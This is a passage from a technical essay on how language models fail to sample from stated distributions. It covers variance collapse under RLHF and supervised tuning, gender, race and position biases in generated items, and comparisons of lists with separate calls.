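With β = 0.001, a c of only 0.00005 would narrow the spread from 10 cm to 3 cm and move the mean from 169 to 172.6 cm. A height 10 cm above or below 173 cm would lose 0.005 in reward.

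These values are close to the mean of 172.7 cm and SD of 3.0 cm that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The example has two adjustable numbers and fits only two figures, so the agreement is not evidence that OpenAI's training worked this way. The example does illustrate that a preference for particular heights can shift the mean as well as narrow the spread, whereas sharpening a normal curve leaves its mean unchanged.

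GX-Chen and colleagues argue more generally that loss of diversity can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. With a weak KL penalty and unequal rewards, the optimum concentrates on the highest reward. With equal rewards, it keeps the reference model's imbalance. Better optimisation would not help in either case, because the optimum itself is narrow.

### Rewarding any correct answer

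Training can reduce variety even when different answers earn equal rewards. The optimum should preserve the variety that already exists, but training does not always reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty, across a range of penalty strengths, ended with the model giving only one of the two answers.

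Most of those runs settled on 1, which was already the more likely answer under the base model. The optimum described above would have kept both answers in their original ratio, so it does not predict that either would disappear. It also cannot explain the runs that did not settle on 1, because equal rewards never reverse which answer is more likely.

Random drift is a possible explanation. Most reinforcement learning for language models is based on policy-gradient training. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved that when this training uses a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and no KL penalty, each step is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just generated. If one correct answer happens to appear more often than expected in one batch, training makes it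 more likely in the next.

In a simplified version, the model is always correct and, after each batch, adopts the exact proportions of that batch. If p is the share of 1s and each batch has n answers, the expected variance of the answers, p(1 − p), is multiplied by 1 − 1/n with each batch. With 64 answers per batch, it falls by 79% after 100 batches. The model eventually gives only one answer, and the chance that this answer is 1 equals the original share of 1s. That would produce the pattern GX-Chen and colleagues found, in which most runs settled on the answer the base model favoured. Real training takes smaller steps, so the drift would be slower.

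Wang and colleagues trained a very small model to find paths through a network. Its answers kept losing diversity even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in larger models, in which training with verifiable rewards often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. This is consistent with the attempts having become too similar.

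Such training could indirectly reduce variation in the heights a model generates. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, and a model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on that answer. If this carries over to requests with many good answers, the model will put most of its probability on one height. OLMo-2's error rose slightly after RLVR, which weakly supports this idea, but two earlier training stages had already raised the error.

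### Supervised tuning on single answers

Training on preferences and rewards cannot fully explain the narrowing. Mistral's average distance from the targets rose by 0.26 after tuning, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama's tuning did include such feedback, and its distance rose less, by 0.15.

In principle, supervised fine-tuning does not favour narrow outputs. Wang and colleagues show that, at the optimum, their path-finding model gives each next step a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If a thousand examples answered the same request with a realistic range of heights, a model that matched those frequencies would reproduce that range.

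Tuning data often pair a prompt with only one response. For that prompt alone, the best fit gives the response a probability of 1, so the model has to learn any variety from similar prompts. The responses may also lack variety. If other language models wrote them and gave 170 cm too often, the tuned model would learn to do the same. The comparisons above do not show how much either factor contributed to Mistral's result.

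Skobelev and colleagues explain why limited data can reduce variety even when the examples are unbiased. They measure concentration by the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. For a fair coin it is 0.5. Suppose small training sets lead half the models to answer heads 60% of the time and the other half to answer tails 60% of the time. The models are fair on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Random errors in the learned probabilities therefore make the models more repetitive on average.

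A systematic error can outweigh this effect in either direction. If the model's starting distribution is more even than the target, incomplete training can leave its outputs too varied. Skobelev and colleagues found both too much and too little variation in instruction-tuned models before any further tuning. Three of the four models they tested repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. On programming problems, the similarity between a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the similarity between human ones. Further supervised tuning on human data moved the models towards the human level from both sides, so supervised tuning does not inherently narrow the outputs, and its effect depends on which examples are used and how many there are.

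### How much a KL penalty protects variety

A KL penalty might prevent collapse because it pulls a model back towards the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes this claim most strongly.

This 2025 paper proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. A normal curve with an SD of 0.9 cm gives every height some probability, but sampling from it would in practice never produce a height of 190 cm.

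*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports more limited protection in a problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, kept using both groups at every penalty strength above zero. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the training, ended up using only one group at every strength. The copy favours answers similar to the one it has seen, which is usually one the model already gives often.

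The result for GRPO conflicts with the test in which Qwen2.5-3B lost one of its two answers despite a penalty. The first experiment used a simple table of 100 probabilities, while the Qwen test used a full language model and is therefore closer to how chatbots are trained. Wang and colleagues found that a penalty preserved diversity in their path-finding model but sometimes reduced its accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and only when developers tune its strength carefully.

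Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the training data, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, which averages over the model's own answers. Textbooks often describe the reverse form as seeking a single peak, but GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for models too simple to represent several. A flexible model can match a distribution with several peaks under either form, so whether it learns several depends on whether the optimum has them.

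Some developers leave the penalty out when they train with verifiable rewards. Even when it is used, the penalty can only preserve the variety that the reference model still has. The reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, and by that stage Tulu-3 had lost more than half of its poems' diversity.

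## How lost spread differs from bias between categories

Heights are ordered and have a mean, so a model can generate heights with the right mean but almost no spread. Gender and ethnicity have no mean, so if a generated population has too many women and too few men, the two errors can't cancel out in an average.

When an attribute has two categories, a model that starts from an even split can't reduce the SD without moving the mean. If each man counts as 1 and each woman as 0, the mean is the share of men, p, and the SD is √(p(1 − p)). Both depend on p, whereas the mean and SD of a normal distribution can change independently. With 49.5% men the SD is 0.50, and with 2.8% men, as in Llama-4's joint test, it is 0.16.

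Lost spread in heights also disadvantages short and tall people. If short means below 159 cm and tall means above 179 cm, the height target contains about 16% short people, 68% in the middle and 16% tall. A normal curve with the same mean but an SD of 3 cm puts 99.9% in the middle. The mean doesn't change because short and tall people disappear in equal numbers.

### Gender and race in the coat experiment

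Zhao and colleagues' prompt gave US Census figures as targets for gender and for race or ethnicity. The table shows the results of both tests, each with 1,000 people per model.

| Model and test | Men | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, joint | 75.0% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, joint | 60.4% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% |
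| DeepSeek-V3.2, alone | 51.9% | 43.3% | 14.0% | 26.3% | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, joint | 29.3% | 57.2% | 27.1% | 10.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, alone | 2.3% | 44.5% | 26.1% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, joint | 31.7% | 70.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, alone | 3.1% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout, joint | 2.8% | 51.3% | 42.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
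| Llama-4-Scout, alone | 0.0% | 93.6% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, joint | 21.3% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, alone | 0.2% | 71.1% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Target | 49.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% |

The gender errors go in both directions. In the joint test, three quarters of the people GPT-4o generated were men, while 97% of Llama-4's were women. When the models chose only gender, four of the five produced at least 96.9% women, and Llama-4 produced no men.

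DeepSeek passed the gender test when it chose gender alone (χ² = 2.3, p = 0.127), the only pass in 20 single-attribute tests (five models, four attributes). This pass is weak evidence that DeepSeek followed the target percentages, because they are so close to an even split that a model that ignored them and chose evenly would almost always pass too. Race is the only category in the experiment with clearly unequal target shares, and DeepSeek failed that test, with about twice the target share of both Black and Asian people.

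Models tend to leave out small groups, much as they leave out very short and very tall people. A correct sampler would place about 34 of 1,000 people in the "other" group, but four of the six models placed nobody there in the joint test. Group size does not fully explain these errors. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, the second largest group in the target, and made a third of its people Asian, five times the target share.

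With more than two categories, a model can get the proportions wrong without losing variety. For race, the chance that two random people belong to the same group (the collision probability) is 39% in the target, 35% for GPT-4o and 29% for DeepSeek when it chose race alone. By this measure, both models' populations are more varied than the target, even though one contains no Hispanic people. Both would pass a test for lost variety, so a tester also has to compare each group's share with its target.

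Other studies find that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people from the answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, and two Llama models produced more men. Of the people GPT-4o invented, 29% were non-binary, a category the coat prompt didn't offer. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared generated workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics and found too many women, Hispanic people and Asian people, and too few White and Black people. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced local views about which jobs are men's or women's when asked directly, but included too many men when writing media content, as real film and television do.

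### Can one cause explain all four attributes?

If sharpening the stated target were the whole explanation, a single exponent γ should account for a model's height, gender, race and colour. Sharpening divides the SD of a normal distribution by √γ, so the heights give an estimate of γ. Llama-3.3's heights had an SD of 4.5 cm when it chose height alone, which implies

γ = (10 / 4.5)² = 4.9

Raising the target shares for gender, race and colour to this power and rescaling them gives a prediction for each attribute. The table lists these predictions for all five models in the single-attribute test. The observed values come from Zhao and colleagues, but the exponents and predictions are not in their paper.

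| Model | γ from height | Women: predicted | Women: observed | White: predicted | White: observed | Top colour: predicted | Top colour: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.9 | 52.5% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 95.5% | 14.3% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 51.7% | 48.1% | 96.8% | 43.3% | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 73.9% | 97.7% | 100% | 44.5% | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 204 | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 14.3% | 75.8% |
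| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2 | 51.1% | 99.8% | 87.8% | 71.1% | 14.3% | 65.5% |

The colours rule out this explanation for every model, because sharpening leaves equal shares equal, so no exponent can turn seven equal colours into 98% green. Gender nearly rules it out too. The target has about one percentage point more women than men, and sharpening would need an exponent of about 170 to produce Llama-3.3's 96.9% women. The same exponent would leave its heights with an SD of 0.8 cm instead of 4.5 cm.

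For race, sharpening would make 99.4% of people White, which is close to Llama-3.3's 95.5%. It would also keep the groups in order of size, so most of the remaining people should have been Hispanic, but none were. DeepSeek and Qwen3 made fewer people White than the target required, which is the opposite of what sharpening would do.

Another objection comes from the joint test, in which Llama-3.3 chose all four attributes together. Its height SD fell from 4.5 to 0.9 cm, which would mean that the exponent γ rose from 4.9 to about 123. A higher exponent should have made gender and race more lopsided, but the share of women fell from 97% to 68% and the share of White people from 96% to 71%.

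The skews in gender and colour must therefore start with preferences in the model or the wording of the prompt, which sharpening may then enlarge. Sharpening with an exponent of 4.9 would turn a two-to-one preference for women into 96.8% women. An initial share of roughly 40% for green could produce the coat colours from Llama-3.3. These starting values are guesses, but they show how a moderate preference could lead to an almost complete collapse. A researcher could check them by reading the model's probabilities for each gender and colour before and after instruction tuning.

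For heights, a preference moves the mean and a loss of spread reduces the SD, so the two can be told apart. Category shares combine both effects, so a figure of 97% women could come from a strong preference with no sharpening or a mild preference with a lot of sharpening.

### Options without a meaning of their own

Letters and digits carry fewer associations than genders or colours, so they give a cleaner test of whether a model follows the proportions it is given. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five uneven targets and an even one, then repeated the test on newer models with 200 separate calls for each target. The table shows how often each model gave its most frequent answer.

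| Target shares | Correct top share | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30, letters | 70% | 100% | 77.0% | 100% | 83.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 70/30, digits | 70% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.7% |
| 50/30/20 | 50% | 98.0% | 94.5% | 100% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 50% | 100% | 65.0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
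| 40/30/15/10/5 | 40% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 98.5% | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Five equal shares | 20% | 94.3% | 46.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |

Every model gave its most common answer too often on every target. GPT-5.4 came closest to the correct share for the top answer on five of the six targets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all 200 calls on five of the six. These figures measure only concentration, because a model's top share can be near the correct value even when the wrong option is its most common answer.

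GPT-4o's results on these targets resemble sharpening of the stated shares. It almost always returned the option with the largest share, even after the researchers swapped the percentages. Adding the percentages to the prompt also made the model more certain. The logit gap between its top two options grew from 6.5 to 14.75 nats for the 70/30 letters and from zero to more than 16 nats for the 40/30/15/10/5 target.

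Even here, no single exponent fits all three targets. Dividing each gap by the gap the target requires gives a γ of about 7 for the 50/30/20 target, 17 for 70/30 and at least 56 for the five-way target. GPT-4o seems to treat the percentages mainly as a sign of which option is best.

The model behaved very differently in the coat experiment, where it chose men three times as often as women although the target had slightly more women. One possible reason is that the model has little to go on for a bare letter except the stated share, whereas its associations from training with a gender or a colour can outweigh that share. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

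### Preferences for a position

A model that chooses from a list may favour a particular position, regardless of which option is there. The height prompt contained no list because it described the target distribution by its mean and standard deviation.

Exam questions are a useful case because the position of the correct answer has no meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' test with 1,000 medical questions, each generated in a separate call, GPT-OSS was told to spread the correct answers evenly but put 54.6% at C and 4.5% at A. All six models failed the chi-square test.

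Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models and five models that also accept images write multiple-choice questions about school subjects, news articles and pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models used D too rarely. When the researchers removed the letters and asked only for four answers and the correct one, the correct answer moved towards the first position. The letters therefore weakened the preference for the first position rather than causing it.

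Telling the models to balance the positions helped in this experiment, particularly with larger models and those that reason before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even distribution on some tasks. Tang and colleagues asked for sets of questions, such as 16 about each article, so a model that wrote several in one reply could balance a new answer against earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues used separate calls, so their models could not do this, which probably explains why a similar instruction left a strong bias in their results.

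The choice of position begins before the model writes the letter. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Using only the activations for the question, before the model had written any options, the classifier predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance. The researchers then altered the activations of Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions whose correct answer had been A. At the most effective layer, this moved the answer to B in just over 22% of cases. Measuring only the probabilities of A to D at the end of the reply would therefore miss part of the process, because the model has already ordered the options by then.

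Models differ in which position they favour, even when they are closely related. Lovering et al. (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of which was more likely. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv et al., 2025) reports that in rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the middle option, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, favoured the first and last.

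Shuffling the list separates a preference for a position from a preference for an option. Suppose a model chooses position k with probability qₖ and pays no attention to what is there. If the order is random, each of the n options occupies each position equally often, so its overall share is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n = 1 / n

If a model chooses only by position, shuffling the options many times gives each one an equal share, however strong the position preference is. So if green still leads after many shuffles, the model must favour green itself. Equal shares are still wrong when the target is uneven, since a 70/30 target would become 50/50.

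Jang and colleagues tested the effect of option order on 13 opinion questions with five-point answer scales. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people and compared its answers with real survey answers. Varying the order of the options between calls reduced the mean total variation distance between the two from 0.481 to 0.416. In a separate run, varying spaces, punctuation and the opening words reduced it only from 0.489 to 0.475. Varying the order removed part of the error on these questions, but most of it remained.

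### The server-inspection test

In the patrol test, Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls to each of three Gemini models. Because the attacker chooses the server that the patrol inspects least, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − the smallest of the four shares

The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Inspecting the four servers equally often limits this rate to 75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of calls, server B in 29.7%, and A or D in the remaining 0.3%.

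The damage here depends only on the category chosen least often, and total variation distance (TV) can be a poor guide to that damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's shares have a TV of 0.50 from an even patrol. A patrol that visited three servers equally and never visited the fourth would have a TV of only 0.25, yet the attack would always succeed.

Missing extreme values can cause similar harm when the model chooses a number. Suppose a guard makes one round every hour and asks a model to pick the minute at random, and the answers cluster around 30. The average is right, but the guard rarely makes a round just after the hour, so an intruder can safely arrive then.

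### Colour as a name and as a number

Colour can fit either case, depending on how it is represented. The coat experiment treated colours as unordered names, such as "green" and "brown". But software can also write a colour as an RGB code, three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Colours then have an average and measurable distances between them, and they can lose spread as heights do.

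In the standard web codes, for example, red is (255, 0, 0), green is (0, 128, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255). The average of all seven coat colours is about (133, 97, 79), a dull brown. A model that gave every coat this code would have the right average but no variation. Someone who sorted the coats by name would find that every coat was brown and see the error immediately.

Colour codes also show how large an error is. In RGB, brown is about 108 units from red, and black is 442 from white. TV gives a swap of brown for red the same value as a swap of black for white, because it compares only the shares of the names. The Wasserstein distance can also be computed for three-number codes, and it would count the black-white swap as about four times as large.

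Colours written as hues need more care. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and 350° and 10° are both shades of red. Their ordinary average is 180°, which is cyan, so a tester has to average directions on the wheel instead. Black and white have no hue. For coats with named colours, counting the names is simpler and loses little information, but colour codes are better for comparing shades that share a name.

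### What averages and counts reveal

Suppose a developer checks 20 replies from the joint test. If they came from Llama-4, about 19 would describe women. A correct sampler would produce 19 or more only about once in 40,000 checks, so a simple count would be enough to show the gender bias. If the replies came from GPT-4o, their average height would be near 172.7 cm. The mean of 20 correctly drawn heights has a standard error of 2.2 cm, so this average is less than two standard errors too high and would probably cause no concern. The developer could find the problem by checking the SD, which at 3 cm is more than four of its own standard errors below the target.

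A count only covers the categories someone thought to include. A tester who counted gender and ethnicity separately could miss that a model made every Asian person a woman. Counting each combination of gender and ethnicity would show this, but it needs a larger sample because each group is smaller.

Differences between categories can also hide lost spread within them. If half of a population were women of exactly 163 cm and half were men of exactly 175 cm, the gender split would be even, the mean would be 169 cm and the SD would be 6 cm, which is higher than any model achieved in the joint test. But the SD within each gender would be zero, so measuring it separately for women and men would reveal the lost spread.

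A shortage of one group can reduce the overall spread. If men are 12 cm taller than women on average and heights have an SD of 7 cm within each gender, a population with equal numbers has an overall SD of 9.2 cm. With only 2.8% men, as in Llama-4's output in the joint test, the overall SD falls to 7.3 cm, although heights vary as much as before within each gender. The mean also falls, from 169 to 163.3 cm. A developer who saw only the heights might mistake this gender bias for variance collapse.

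Lost spread in height leaves out very short and very tall people, while a bias between categories leaves out or overrepresents whole groups. An image collection built from GPT-4o's thousand descriptions would have no pictures of Hispanic people, although the instructions called for about 200.

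## Single answers, lists and reasoning

Values generated in a single list usually match the target distribution more closely than values from separate calls, because each new value can depend on the earlier ones. But this dependence means the values are not independent samples, and a very long list can drift away from the target again.

### How a list fills its gaps

In a list, a model draws the height in position t from

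P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which can change with every height already on the list. Suppose that a model makes 96% of its coats green in separate calls, but in a list it never repeats a colour until it has used all seven. Every list of 70 coats then contains exactly ten of each colour. The preference for green is as strong as before, but it affects only the order of the coats.

The first value in a list has nothing before it, so across repeated requests it should vary about as little as a single answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues checked this by repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for lists of 1,024 values. Across the lists, neither the first nor the second value followed the target distribution, and when the numbers were meant to be normally distributed, the first value always fell within a very small range. A developer who makes many calls and keeps only the first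 few values of each list would lose most of the benefit of asking for lists.

### Fifteen distributions, two ways of asking

Zhao and colleagues compared lists with separate calls, using 11 models and 15 named distributions. The list prompt asked for exactly 1,000 independent samples in one reply. The other prompt asked for one number, and they sent it 1,000 times. The distributions ranged from a 70/30 split between 1 and 0 to the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. A model passed on a distribution if its p-value was above 1%, so a correct sampler would pass on all 15 about 86% of the time.

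When the models wrote lists, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution in 15. GPT-4o passed six, Kimi-K2 three, and GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-pro and GPT-OSS two each. In separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, while Llama-4 passed the 70/30 split. Five of the other models did about as badly on that split as a model that always answers 1.

The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distances for eight of the models. The uniform target runs from 0 to 1, and the normal target has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

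| Model | Uniform: list | Uniform: separate | Normal: list | Normal: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
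| Llama-4-Scout | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Correct sampler (typical) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Always the middle value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every model did better with lists than with separate calls, but by very different amounts. Gemma-3's distance for the normal target fell from 0.72 to 0.15, while DeepSeek's fell only from 0.49 to 0.43. On the height target's scale, where the SD is 10 cm, GPT-4o's distances correspond to 2.7 cm for separate calls and 1.0 cm for the list. In separate calls, both Llama models did worse on the uniform target than a model that always answers 0.5.

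In Zhao and colleagues' tests of lists, pass rates did not fall steadily as distributions became more complex, although they also conclude that sampling gets steadily worse with complexity. Across all the models, 11 of 33 tests passed in the simplest group of distributions, 1 of 44 in the middle group and 6 of 88 in the most complex group. Their table also marks a pass for GPT-4o on the Cauchy distribution and for Llama-4 on the chi-square distribution, although they write that no model passed on either.

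The average distance rises from group to group, partly because the distributions have different scales. The uniform distribution has an SD of 0.29 and the chi-square distribution has an SD of 3.2, so an equally serious error produces a distance about 11 times as large for the chi-square. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, so the true distance from it is infinite, and any figure for it depends on which extreme values happen to be in the reference sample.

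### Two earlier studies of lists

Results for lists were somewhat better in an earlier study, *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024). Gu, Pang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, for lists of 100 values from everyday situations such as dice rolls, marks in maths tests and births per hour. Pass rates ranged from 0% for every model on births to 55% for Claude 2.1 on dice rolls.

The shorter lists explain part of the contrast with later results, since a KS test with 100 values misses gaps that a test with 1,000 would detect. The marks test has another weakness, because its prompt gave an average of 70 but no standard deviation and so didn't specify how widely the marks should vary. Gu, Pang and colleagues themselves concluded that the models understood probability distributions but struggled to sample from them.

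Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, reached the opposite conclusion about lists. They gave Meta's early LLaMA models up to ten example values and found that separate draws generally matched the target distribution better than values generated one after another. The smaller models ended up repeating a few values in longer sequences, so the researchers limited each sequence to ten values.

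Renda and colleagues' set-up favoured separate draws. For separate draws, they calculated the exact probability of every answer at a temperature of 1, which leaves no sampling error. They generated the sequences at a temperature of 0.8, with top-p and top-k limits, and estimated the distribution from only 100 values. With 100 values and ten equally likely groups, even a correct sampler has a total variation distance of about 0.12 from the true distribution. They warn that sequences might do better with other settings.

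How much a list helps also depends on the type of model. Most of the models tested were base models, whose separate answers are already fairly varied, so asking for a list could add less variation. It could add much more with an instruction-tuned model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten.

### Very long lists

Asking a model for a longer list can move the values further from the target distribution, even though a larger sample should be closer to it. Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for lists of between 50 and 2,000 values from the normal distribution and the 70/30 split. As the lists grew longer, their distance from the target fell at first, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values.

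The paper divides this curve into a correction gain and a drift. If the distance were 0.30 after 50 values, 0.10 after 500 and 0.25 after 2,000, the gain would be 0.20 and the drift 0.15. The two add up to the total change by definition, so they only describe the curve and don't explain why it has this shape.

Language models tend to continue any pattern in the preceding text, which is one likely cause of the drift. In one list that Gu and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 40 varied digits and then repeated the cycle 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 until the end. Models also produce the wrong number of values. When asked for 1,024 values, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote more than 10,000. Qwen3 models often wrote a few values followed by an ellipsis.

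Zhao and colleagues report that the distance also rose gradually as they made more separate calls. The number of calls can't be the cause, because no call has any record of the others. Abaskohi and colleagues report a change in the other direction. The pass rate of Ministral-3-3B, measured on 100 values, rose from 16.6% to 19.4% when they made 1,000 calls per problem instead of 100. Chance, changes in the service or the choice of which 100 values to test could explain such differences.

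### Putting earlier answers into the prompt

A program that makes separate calls can still show the model its earlier answers by adding them to each prompt. Gu and colleagues tried two versions of this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking it to choose a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. One prompt included all the digits chosen so far, and the other included only the last one.

| Method | Shares of the digits | Order of the digits |
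|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | Very uneven | No clear pattern |
| Last digit in the prompt | Very uneven | Jumps between 1 or 2 and 7 |
| All earlier digits in the prompt | Nearly even | Avoids recent digits |
| One list | Nearly even | Can repeat every ten digits |

A model given only its last digit can avoid repeating it but cannot identify which digits are missing, so it cannot even out the shares. With the full record, it can favour digits that it has used too rarely. This was enough for digits, but for a normal distribution the full record only improved the match without making it good. A normal distribution requires different shares for different ranges of values, whereas digits only need to appear equally often.

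The full record did not help every model, since Qwen3-32B's digits remained uneven. Supplying it is also slow, because each call must wait for the previous answer. In an older test with GPT-3.5, Gu, Pang and colleagues asked for 100 values one at a time in the same conversation. For all but one distribution, the results were no better than those from a single list, and often worse.

### Why a correct histogram is not enough

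A histogram counts how often each value occurs but ignores the order. Autocorrelation measures whether values a certain number of places apart tend to move together. For values k places apart, it is

ρₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean and the distance k is called the lag. Independent draws have an autocorrelation close to 0 at every lag, and with 1,024 values it should usually stay within 0.06 of zero. A list of heights that alternates between 159 and 179 cm has the correct mean and SD, but an autocorrelation of about −1 at lag 1 and 1 at lag 2.

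With all earlier digits in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's autocorrelation was slightly negative for lags of one to ten. Avoiding recent values makes autocorrelation negative. Suppose, for example, that a model chooses evenly among the nine digits that differ from the last one. After a 0, the next digit averages 5, and after a 9 it averages 4. Each increase of 1 in the last digit lowers the expected next digit by a ninth, so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is −0.11. All ten digits still appear equally often, but the model never repeats a digit, whereas a correct sampler does so 10% of the time.

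People who invent random sequences make the same mistake. In the published examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly stated in its reasoning that the earlier digits were irrelevant, but still tended to choose a different digit from the last one.

This dependence causes several practical problems. A patrol that inspects servers A, B, C and D in a fixed cycle visits each one equally often, but an attacker who notices the cycle always succeeds, compared with 75% of the time against a random patrol. If a model avoids repeating recent heights and a program pairs neighbouring people on its list as couples, tall people will tend to be paired with short ones. Lists can also be too regular. The number of 7s in 100 independent random digits typically differs from ten by about three, but it is always ten in lists that cycle through all ten digits. A researcher who compared many such lists to see how much a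 survey result could vary by chance would find no variation.

The regularity also makes statistical tests easier to pass. The p-values of the KS and chi-square tests assume independent draws. A list that matches the target more closely than independent draws usually would gets a high p-value, so some of the passes in Zhao and colleagues' list results may overstate how well the models sampled.

When a model generates two attributes, such as height and weight, the relationship between them also needs checking, since taller people tend to weigh more. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Kimi-K2 and Gemma-3 for pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5. In the lists, all three models passed the test on the second number alone, but none passed when the test covered only the pairs whose first number was above zero.

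*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found the same trade-off in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Separate draws matched the target distribution less closely than lists did, but the values within a list were highly autocorrelated. Redrawing the values in a list a few at a time, while showing the model the others, gave a histogram closer to the target than separate draws did and less autocorrelation than an ordinary list.

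### UnpredictaBench

Abaskohi and colleagues released UnpredictaBench in June 2026 to test separate calls on a wider range of problems. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the benchmark's 448 problems from 40 known distributions. Of these, 238 describe a distribution or a situation in words, and 160 show a short Python program and ask for a possible output. A human annotator wrote the other 50, which cover real-world events (such as which of two network packets arrives first) and the shuffling of short lists.

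The main score, KS@N, is the share of problems whose N samples pass the benchmark's KS test. The test is lenient, rejecting samples only when the p-value is below 0.0001. The table gives the scores at four values of N and the approximate KS statistic above which the test rejects. The row of KS statistics is calculated from the p-value threshold and is not in the paper.

| | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
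|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KS statistic that passes | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 88.6% | 77.2% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
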